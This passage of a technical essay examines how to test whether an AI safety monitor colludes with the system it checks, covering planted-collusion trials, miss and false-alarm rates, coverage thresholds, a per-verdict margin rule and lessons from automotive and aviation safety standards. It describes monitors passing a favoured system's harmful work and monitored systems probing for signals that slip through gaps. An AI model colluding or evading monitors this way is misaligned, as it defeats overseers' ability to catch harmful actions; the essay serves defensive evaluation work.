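Catching three saboteurs out of three is therefore compatible with a miss rate of almost two in three. The same formula applies to false alarms, so raising none on two benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. Taylor and colleagues, who used ten models across a trial game and the main one, likewise say they cannot offer statistical guarantees. One miss in 60 cases raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 4.9% to 7.7%, and the analyst would need 93 cases in total with only one miss to bring it back to 5%.

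Each monitor counts as one case, however many items the analyst examines from it. The cases must also be independent, which is harder to achieve. A team could easily produce 60 planted monitors by running each of six training methods ten times with the data in a different order. But when Szablewski and colleagues retrained models on reordered data, the hidden behaviour was usually about as easy to find as before. If success depends mainly on the training method, the 60 monitors amount to about six cases, and the bound is 39% rather than 5%.

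### False alarms on clean monitors

An analyst can catch every planted monitor by reporting collusion in every monitor tested, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate. The table shows how both rates affect the estimate of a reviewer who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the real monitor colludes.

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of collusion if the analyst reports it | Chance of collusion if the analyst finds none |
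|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 25% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |

False alarms greatly reduce the value of a report of collusion but hardly affect that of a clean result, which depends mostly on the miss rate. The reviewer still needs both rates, because a developer whose analyst raises false alarms on a quarter of clean monitors will be tempted to dismiss a true report or ask for a stricter standard of evidence. A stricter standard produces more misses, so the analyst has to measure both rates under the standard that will apply to the real monitor.

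By Molinari and Bettineschi's figures, treating the suspicious words as an alarm would give a detection rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 33%. An alarm would then raise the reviewer's estimate from 10% to only 22%.

False-alarm rates can also differ between the models used to set a threshold and the models under test. Mohsin and Rahman used agents that collude on instruction to set a threshold that should have given 1% false alarms. When they tested agents with collusion in their weights, their best probe caught every colluding group at this threshold. But it also flagged 21% of groups whose agents had honest training and 28% of groups with the original model. For a reviewer who initially saw a 10% chance of collusion, an alarm would have been right 92% of the time at the intended 1% rate, but only 28% to 35% of the time at the actual rates. A different probe, trained on agents' own choices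 to join or refuse, gave no false alarms on the honestly trained or original models but caught only 14% of the colluders.

### Why planted behaviour may be easier to find

The main weakness of any such test is that planted collusion may look different from collusion that arose during ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which leaves traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 such models with their originals on the first few tokens of unrelated text. The average difference in activations often revealed the subject of the extra training. An AI investigator given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better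 at identifying details.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because all the training examples were about the same subject. A monitor trained only on examples of leaving one system's code unflagged might likewise carry a trace of that system on every input. An analyst would then find the planted collusion easily, but might miss real collusion that left no such trace.

Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the training method matters by using seven methods to plant three harmless habits in small models. One habit was mentioning submarines in any military context. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It led to the right answer 41.1% of the time for models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time for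 models that had learned the habit by imitating another trained model's responses.

They also tried a public dictionary for the original Gemma 3 1B on 12 of the trained models. With 50 general prompts, the share of active features related to the habit rose above the noise level in only one model. With prompts about military topics, it did so in all five of the submarine-habit models they tested. The prompts made little difference for a habit of favouring Italian food. The AI judge that assessed the feature labels knew what the habit was, which made the tests easier to pass, and the noise levels were rough estimates. Even so, the submarine results are a good reason to give analysts harmful items from the favoured system as well as general traffic.

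Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find by damaging the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models. They found that a simple method for translating activations into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to sandbag may be harder to detect than one that starts sandbagging by accident.

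Rose and colleagues found that detectors fitted to instructed collusion transferred only partly to settings where collusion had emerged without instructions. Mohsin and Rahman's best probe was at chance (0.50) on one set of conversations with such uninstructed collusion, while a classifier that only counted words reached 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. Near-perfect results on planted collusion therefore give little assurance that a method will work on other kinds. The argument that sabotage must trigger a known feature has the same weakness if its evidence comes from models with planted sabotage.

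### Making the test harder and more realistic

The most useful improvement is to plant the collusion in several different ways and report the miss rate for each. In Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, average success ranged from 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2% for the hardest. A reviewer who saw only the easiest would have trusted the tools too much. Szablewski and colleagues recommend including models that learned the behaviour by imitation, because these take few resources to make and are hard to interpret. They also recommend models whose original training data included the behaviour.

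Other methods are meant to keep the planted model close to a normal one. Wang and colleagues prefer training on pairs of better and worse responses to training on examples alone. They then average the trained weights with the original ones, which keeps more of the model's general ability but somewhat weakens the planted behaviour. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) adds reinforcement learning after training on documents and examples. The resulting models kept almost all their capabilities, and their preferences stayed much more coherent than those of earlier planted models.

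Mixing unrelated text into the training data is less dependable. Minder and colleagues found that it removed most of the traces. But in eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, it made the habit harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

The dictionary should also not be tailored to the planted collusion, since it may have no feature for a rare signal in real use. The training team should therefore choose the favoured system and any secret signal after the dictionary is finished. If analysing the real monitor involves training a new dictionary, the analyst should do the same for each test monitor, with collusive items as rare as they would be in real traffic.

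Finally, the analyst can plot the detection rate against coverage to find out whether coverage predicts success. One way to vary coverage is to withhold some of the feature labels. Suppose analysts examine 60 planted monitors at four levels of labelled share, measured on harmful items that the monitors passed:

| Labelled share of the verdict score | Planted monitors detected |
|---|---|
| 30% | 14 of 60 |
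| 50% | 31 of 60 |
| 70% | 46 of 60 |
| 90% | 47 of 60 |

Increasing coverage leads to many more detections up to 70%, but almost none beyond that. The 13 monitors that remain undetected probably collude in a way that coverage does not measure, such as by changing where they attend or using a feature with an innocent label, so labelling more features would be a poor use of the analyst's time.

Each coverage level needs analysts who have not seen the monitors before, or an AI investigator that starts fresh each time. The team should plot a separate curve for each way of planting the collusion. If an analysis with 70% coverage detects most of the monitors trained directly to collude but few of those that learned to by imitation, a reviewer cannot treat 70% as a safe level for a monitor whose collusion, if any, has an unknown origin.

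## Setting coverage thresholds for a monitor

A developer seeking approval for a monitor needs to know beforehand how complete the explanation of the monitor's decisions has to be. No AI standard sets this threshold, and Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are not even settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Reviewers therefore have to set their own thresholds, and what they choose to measure matters more than the number they require.

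### Five possible thresholds

The numbers in the left-hand column are illustrative.

| Threshold | What meeting it excludes | Nearest published result |
|---|---|---|
| Content FVU below 10% | Large shifts on more than about a tenth of inputs | 11–28% after Delisle and Tan's correction |
| 99% verdict agreement in the splice test | Missing information deciding more than 1% of the tested verdicts | None for a monitor |
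| Replacement score of at least 0.9 | Much of the influence on the verdict passing through error nodes | 0.62 on average for Zhuo and colleagues' best transcoder |
| Labelled share of at least 90% | Large contributions without a tested label | None for a verdict |
| Labelled part fixes each verdict by more than the remainder | The remainder deciding an examined verdict | None |

A ceiling on content FVU, the share of variance that the dictionary misses outside the dominant direction, is the easiest coverage threshold to check and the easiest to meet without understanding anything. If each activation has 4,096 entries, a dictionary of 8,192 features, one for the positive values and one for the negative values of each entry, reconstructs every activation perfectly. It explains nothing, because its features are just the original numbers. A ceiling on FVU is therefore meaningless without a limit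 on the number of active features.

The same useless dictionary would score 100% in the splice test, which runs the monitor on reconstructions and compares the verdicts. Agreement on verdicts is still a better requirement than low FVU, because it concerns the monitor's decisions. But agreement can be high just because most scores are so far from zero that no ordinary error would change the verdict. The closest published test replaced all the feed-forward blocks of Ameisen and colleagues' small model at once, and the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the prompts. Replacing one layer of a monitor that chooses between two words should change the output less often.

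The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the verdict travels from the input through features alone. A graph built from every neuron scores 1.0, so a threshold on this score also needs a limit on the number of active units. A minimum of 0.9 would reject all the dictionary-based graphs whose scores appear in earlier sections. Those scores come mostly from short prompts, and they don't account for the step that frozen attention hides.

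A minimum labelled share requires someone to describe the features and test the descriptions. An analyst can meet it by making the label test easier, so the reviewer has to specify the test as well as the percentage. The share also adds up the sizes of the contributions, regardless of whether they push towards "flag" or "pass". Suppose the labelled features contribute +4.6 and −4.4 to the verdict score on a harmful item, and the remainder contributes −1.0. The labelled share is 9.0/10.0, or 90%. The monitor passes the item with a score of −0.8, but the labelled features alone would have flagged it with a score of +0.2.

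### The per-verdict margin rule

A reviewer can avoid this problem by applying a rule to each verdict separately. Let *L* be the net contribution of the labelled features, after the analyst has moved any part that error nodes supplied to the error total. Let *U* be the sum of the absolute contributions of everything else. A pass meets the rule if

*L* < 0 and |*L*| > *U*

A flag meets the rule if *L* > *U*. The rule uses absolute contributions because opposing effects among the unlabelled features can cancel out. Suppose the labelled features contribute −1.5, one unlabelled feature contributes +2.0 because the code is harmful, and another contributes −2.0 because of who wrote it. The unlabelled contributions add up to zero, but without the author feature the score would have been +0.5 and the monitor would have flagged the item. Here *U* is 4.0, so the decision to pass the item does not meet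 the rule.

If a pass meets the rule, removing any part of the remainder cannot turn it into a flag, at least according to the attribution. The worst case removes every contribution towards "pass" from the remainder and keeps every contribution towards "flag". Even then, the score is at most *L* + *U*, which is negative.

The labelled share needed to meet the rule depends on how far the labelled features agree with each other. Let *c* be |*L*| divided by the sum of their absolute contributions, so that *c* is 1 when they all push the same way. The rule then requires

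labelled share > 1/(1 + *c*)

| Agreement among labelled features (*c*) | Labelled share needed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 91% |

A single minimum labelled share would therefore be too strict for clear verdicts and too lenient for close ones. Nobody has published what proportion of a monitor's verdicts meet the rule. Birardi and Paulo's two sets of labelled groups had replacement scores of 0.53 and 0.30 on one factual prompt. If those were labelled shares, 0.53 would meet the rule only if nearly all the labelled features agreed, and 0.30 could not meet it.

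Error nodes are a weak point because each one enters *U* as a single number and may contain opposing effects. Swapping errors between matched inputs is a more useful check than assuming that each error makes the largest contribution its length allows, which is that length multiplied by the length of the score's gradient. This upper bound is far too loose, because in 4,096 dimensions an error in a random direction typically contributes about one sixty-fourth of it, so nearly every verdict would fail.

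A monitor often passes an item because nothing in it looks harmful. Inactive features contribute nothing to the score, so the pass comes mostly from constants, such as the biases in the monitor's layers. The analyst can reasonably count these constants as part of *L*, since they are the same for every author. But if the item is harmful, something may have suppressed the features that would normally respond to the harm. The analyst should therefore run a probe for harm on the original activations. If the probe detects harm in an item the monitor passed, that pass should fail the rule whatever the values of *L* and *U*.

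An analyst can also meet the rule without understanding the verdict. For example, a feature labelled "promotes the word 'pass'" could supply most of *L*, so such labels should not count. Labels that are true but incomplete are harder to exclude. The contributions also come from a graph with frozen attention, so the analyst should take a sample of items, set the remainder to its average value, let the attention patterns change and check whether the verdict stays the same.

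### Coverage targets for cars and aircraft

Some industries have had coverage requirements for many years. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, cite ISO 26262, for electrical and electronic systems in cars, and DO-178C, for aircraft software, as standards that set the amount of safety work for a given level of risk. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so developers have to decide how much safety work is enough.

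ISO 26262 grades each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how easily someone could control it. The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the most demanding. For the top three levels, the standard gives targets for hardware faults:

| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | 90% | 60% |
| ASIL C | 97% | 80% |
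| ASIL D | 99% | 90% |

The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's failure rate that comes from faults that cannot directly cause the hazard, because they are harmless on their own or a safety mechanism handles them. If the safety-related parts of a brake controller have 1,000 failures per billion hours, ASIL D allows at most 10 of those to disable the brakes directly. The latent-fault metric concerns faults, such as a broken warning circuit, that go unnoticed until a second fault makes them dangerous.

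DO-178C bases its coverage requirements on how severe a failure would be, instead of setting a percentage of this kind. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Developers write tests from the software's requirements and then check which code the tests exercised. At level C the tests must execute every statement, and at level B they must also exercise both outcomes of every decision. At level A developers must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

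If any code remains uncovered, even 2%, the developers have to find out why and resolve the gap. They may need to add a missing test or correct a requirement. They must remove code that serves no purpose, and if code is switched off in this version of the aircraft, they must show that it cannot run by accident.

The requirement to account for whatever is left uncovered transfers well to a monitor, although the coverage measure itself would be useless for a neural network, because one input executes practically all of the code. An analyst could list every unlabelled feature and error node that contributes more than a set amount towards passing harmful items, and investigate each one. More testing will show a clear meaning for some. Others will only correct a feature that the dictionary activates too strongly, or will change no verdict when the analyst removes them. If any remain unexplained,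 the verdicts that depend on them should go to another reviewer.

### Why targets for random faults transfer poorly

The 99% in ISO 26262 is meaningful because engineers can estimate how often hardware parts fail, and because a worn-out component doesn't fail in a particular way to escape a diagnostic test. If the tests cover 99% of the failure rate, about 1% of failures go undetected. ISO 26262 does not set such percentages for software, whose faults are design mistakes rather than random breakdowns, and instead calls for more rigorous development and testing. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks on a car's systems.

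Collusion is more like a design fault or an attack than a worn-out part. Once training has produced it, the monitor will collude whenever the same conditions recur. The 1% that an explanation leaves out may therefore account for none of the monitor's collusive passes or all of them.

Collusion can also become concentrated in the gap. A monitored system trying to get harmful work past the monitor can test many styles or signals and keep using whichever one works. The developer could produce the same result by accident. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a monitor, examines each with the same dictionary and discards those with suspicious features. If any of the ten collude, the team is most likely to keep those whose collusion the dictionary does not show. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes the same imbalance in computer security, where a defender has to worry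 about the whole system and an attacker needs only one gap.

This is a reason not to read a coverage figure as a detection rate. Coverage is still useful, because higher coverage leaves fewer places for collusive logic and makes each easier to investigate. ISO 26262's method of grading hazards also remains useful, since it does not depend on faults being random.

### How reviewers of AI safety cases treat gaps

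Reviewers of AI safety arguments have mostly used lists of specific doubts instead of coverage thresholds. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call these doubts defeaters in Assurance 2.0, their method for safety cases in general. One defeater for a monitor might be that the analyst trained the dictionary on web pages, so it may lack features for agent transcripts. The developer has to show that the doubt is wrong, change the system or the argument, or justify accepting the remaining risk.

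Barrett, Fox and colleagues used this method to estimate confidence in part of a safety case about cyber misuse. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component (0.95^(1/7) = 0.993). They doubted that anyone could justify such high figures. An argument based on a partial explanation could easily have seven components too, including the dictionary's accuracy, the labels and the choice of test items. If each has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 48%.

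They suggest two ways to improve on this. The developer can support the same claim with several different arguments, so that it still has support if one of them fails. The developer can also make a weaker claim with more confidence, for example that at most one pass in 10,000 is collusive, rather than that the monitor never colludes.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. Evidence from a partial explanation may likewise be strong for the items examined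 and weak for everything else.

DeepMind had listed several defeaters but still expected its argument to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They hold that nobody can accept the residual risk of a safety case until the developer has dealt with every defeater. By this standard, an analyst cannot report 92% coverage of a monitor's verdicts and leave the other 8% to a paragraph on limitations.

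The reviewers also questioned DeepMind's premise that an AI system would need great skill at concealment to cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes, leading to losses of more than $460 million. Neither failure required concealment. These examples show the danger of setting a monitor's threshold only as a percentage of verdicts, since a single action that the monitor passes may be enough to cause the harm.

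A reviewer can meet all the formal requirements and still not understand the monitor. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose two documents meant to let others check the decision-maker's understanding. One of them, the Understanding Basis, sets out the argument and its evidence, and justifies treating each simplification as "true enough" for the decision. Freezing a monitor's attention patterns is one such simplification.

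The other document, the Personal Understanding Statement, records whether the decision-maker can explain the case, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. It also lists what the person does not grasp and whether that matters. The researchers showed that they could devise tests for these abilities, but no one has taken the tests yet. A test of prediction for a monitor could show the reviewer the labelled features for 50 passes, make a small change to each item and ask the reviewer to predict the monitor's new verdict. If the reviewer does no better than someone who has seen only the items, the explanation has not added much understanding, whatever its coverage.

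### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments by asking whether each gap in the evidence could change the conclusion. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. It listed nine minor issues and three significant ones, but no critical issues, meaning problems severe enough to affect the key conclusion.

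In that review, METR gave little weight to Anthropic's successful audits of models with planted behaviours, because those behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger. The audits were therefore little evidence of whether Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated misalignment. METR also recommended testing Anthropic's monitors on models with planted behaviours or on real incidents that people had identified.

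The review also shows why a reviewer should ask for the evidence behind a reassuring answer. Anthropic first reported that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR was more critical in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) covers Anthropic's models as of summer 2026. The reviewers' best guess was again that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version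 of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing.

A reviewer could accept a monitor whose explanation has large gaps because the monitor seems too weak to collude skilfully. The approval should state that reason, and would stop being valid if the developer replaced the monitor with a more capable model, even if the new explanation had the same coverage.

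### How much explanation to demand

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability should aim for completeness. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) suggests that listing all of a model's features would be a promising way to become confident that the model will never deliberately deceive anyone. This reasoning is sound, because only a complete list can support the claim that something is absent. But the feature dictionaries trained since then are far from complete, and retraining one often produces different features. Even a complete list would not show how the monitor combines its features.

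In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that either interpretability or tests of behaviour can provide highly reliable safeguards with current approaches. He recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several. On this view, a partial explanation is worth having if it catches some collusion that the other layers miss. This standard fits the evidence on dictionary methods better than requiring a complete explanation does. The danger is that people can excuse a weak layer by pointing to the others, so someone still has to measure what each layer adds.

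A stricter option is to replace labels with a formal measure of understanding. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that find the largest number in a short list. Running the model on every possible input can prove such a bound without any understanding of the model, but it takes a great deal of computation. A proof that uses the model's mechanism can be much shorter. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding, and that a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound.

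Nobody can test a monitor on every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^10,000 possible items of 2,000 tokens. A short proof about its behavior on all of them would therefore be excellent evidence of understanding, and it would not depend on anyone's labels. The main obstacle is that small errors without any apparent structure add up as the proof moves through the model. The models used to study this method had one attention layer and no feed-forward blocks, so it is a long way from being usable on a monitor.

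The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, has proposed a less demanding measure called surprise accounting. Hilton (2024) describes it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The total to minimise is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits, and an event with a probability of one half has a surprise of one bit. Suppose a monitor gives 1,000 verdicts, and without an explanation each is as hard to predict as a coin toss. The total is then 1,000 bits. An explanation that takes 300 bits to state and leaves 0.2 bits of surprise per verdict reduces the total to 500 bits. An explanation that predicts every verdict but takes 2,000 bits to state is worse than no explanation. The measure thus penalises an analyst who adds thousands of special cases to raise coverage,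 which none of the five thresholds does. Nobody yet knows how to calculate this measure for a large language model.

### A worked acceptance rule

The rule below combines the per-verdict margin with a planted test, in which the analyst examines monitors that another team has trained to collude. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose a monitor has passed 100,000 items in a month, and the developer proposes this procedure:

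1. The analyst fixes the dictionary, the label tests and the layers to examine before seeing any results.
2. The analyst applies the margin rule and the probe for harm to every pass.
3. Each pass that fails either check goes to a second reviewer, who reads the item without seeing the first verdict.
4. If the second reviewer finds a harmful item, the analyst resubmits it to the monitor under other authors' names and in other styles. The developer withdraws the monitor if favouritism explains the pass.
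5. The analyst applies the same procedure to 60 monitors with planted collusion and to a similar number of clean ones.

Of the 100,000 passes, 92,000 meet the rule. The second reviewer reads the other 8,000, which takes about 670 hours at five minutes each, and finds some honest mistakes but no favouritism. In the planted test, the procedure identifies all 60 colluding monitors and raises no false alarms.

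The labelled features account for 92% of the monitor's passes, and some of those labels may be incomplete. This does not mean that the monitor is 92% certain to be honest, or that at most 8% of its passes could be collusive. The evidence about collusion comes from the planted test, in which all 60 cases were caught. That puts the miss rate below 4.9% with 95% confidence, provided that real collusion would be as easy to find as the planted kind. If the reviewer initially saw a 10% chance of collusion, a miss rate of 4.9% would reduce it to about 0.5%.

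Suppose the analyst labels more features and 97% of passes meet the rule. The second reviewer then has only 3,000 items to read, which saves about 420 hours, but the claim about collusion is no stronger. It could become weaker if some of the new labels are incomplete and more collusive passes now meet the rule, and the analyst would have to repeat the planted test to find out. In the original case, if the procedure had missed 12 of the 60 planted monitors, the reviewer's estimate would have been about 2% instead of 0.5%, even though 92% of passes would still have met the rule.

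The planted monitors also show what share of collusive passes meet the margin rule. Suppose 30% do, because the favouritism acts through a feature with an innocent label. If the real monitor had made 40 collusive passes, about 12 would be among the 92,000 passes that meet the rule and 28 among the 8,000 that don't. A second reviewer who checked the 8,000 and recognised half of the harmful items would find about 14. That would be enough to expose the monitor, but the other 26 harmful items would have gone through.

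If the second reviewer reads a random sample of 300 of the 92,000 items and finds nothing harmful, up to about 1% of the 92,000, or roughly 900 items, could still be harmful. It is better to choose the items that could do the most damage and those closest to failing the margin rule or the probe for harm than to sample at random.

The second reviewer must also be independent and attentive. The external review of DeepMind's case says that AI systems can make the same mistakes as each other and that tired or hurried people rely too heavily on automation. The developer can test the second reviewer by adding known harmful items to the 8,000 and counting how many the reviewer finds.

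### Matching the demand to the weight of the evidence

How strict the reviewer should be depends on how much else supports the claim. Let *p* be the initial chance that the monitor colludes, *b* the chance that all the other checks would miss it and *m* the chance that the explanation would miss it. If the checks fail independently, the chance that the monitor colludes and nobody notices is *p* × *b* × *m*. To keep this below a tolerable level *T*, the explanation's miss rate has to satisfy

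*m* ≤ *T* ÷ (*p* × *b*)

The table shows the result for an initial chance of 10% and a tolerable level of 0.1%. The last column gives the number of planted monitors the analyst would have to examine, without missing any, for 95% confidence.

| Chance that the other checks miss collusion | Highest acceptable miss rate | Planted monitors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 14 |
| 20% | 5% | 59 |
| 100% (no other checks) | 1% | 299 |

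A fairly small trial could thus be enough to justify a partial explanation if the developer uses it only to support strong behavioural tests. Relying on the explanation alone takes about 20 times as many planted monitors, built in different enough ways to count as separate cases. If the tolerable level were 0.01%, relying on it alone would take about 3,000 planted monitors. No one is likely to build that many, so a reviewer should not accept a partial explanation as the only safeguard where one collusive pass could be catastrophic.

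The tolerable level should depend on the same considerations as in ISO 26262. A monitor that checks code before engineers read it can do limited damage, because the engineers may catch what it misses. A monitor that alone decides whether code reaches a hospital's systems needs a much lower *T*. The reviewer should also consider whether anyone could reverse a wrong pass in time.

Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation. Anthropic combines evidence in a similar way in its 2026 report, rating unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely" on four grounds, each of which alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". This is reasonable if the grounds would fail for different reasons. But a dictionary is also likely to lack a rare signal that no behavioural test includes. If the two checks always missed the same monitors, the second would add nothing, and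 a reviewer who had counted on miss rates of 20% and 5% would face a combined miss rate of at least 5% rather than the 1% expected under independence. The planted test can measure this overlap if the analyst records which monitors each check misses.

Finally, the demand should cover changes to the monitor. Dykstra lists maintenance over time as a condition for relying on something that people only partly understand, and proposes "invalidation latency" as one of two measures. For a monitor, this could be how long people keep relying on the explanation after something undermines it, such as retraining or a new kind of input. If the developer retrains the monitor every week but repeats the analysis every three months, the explanation will usually describe a model that is no longer in use.
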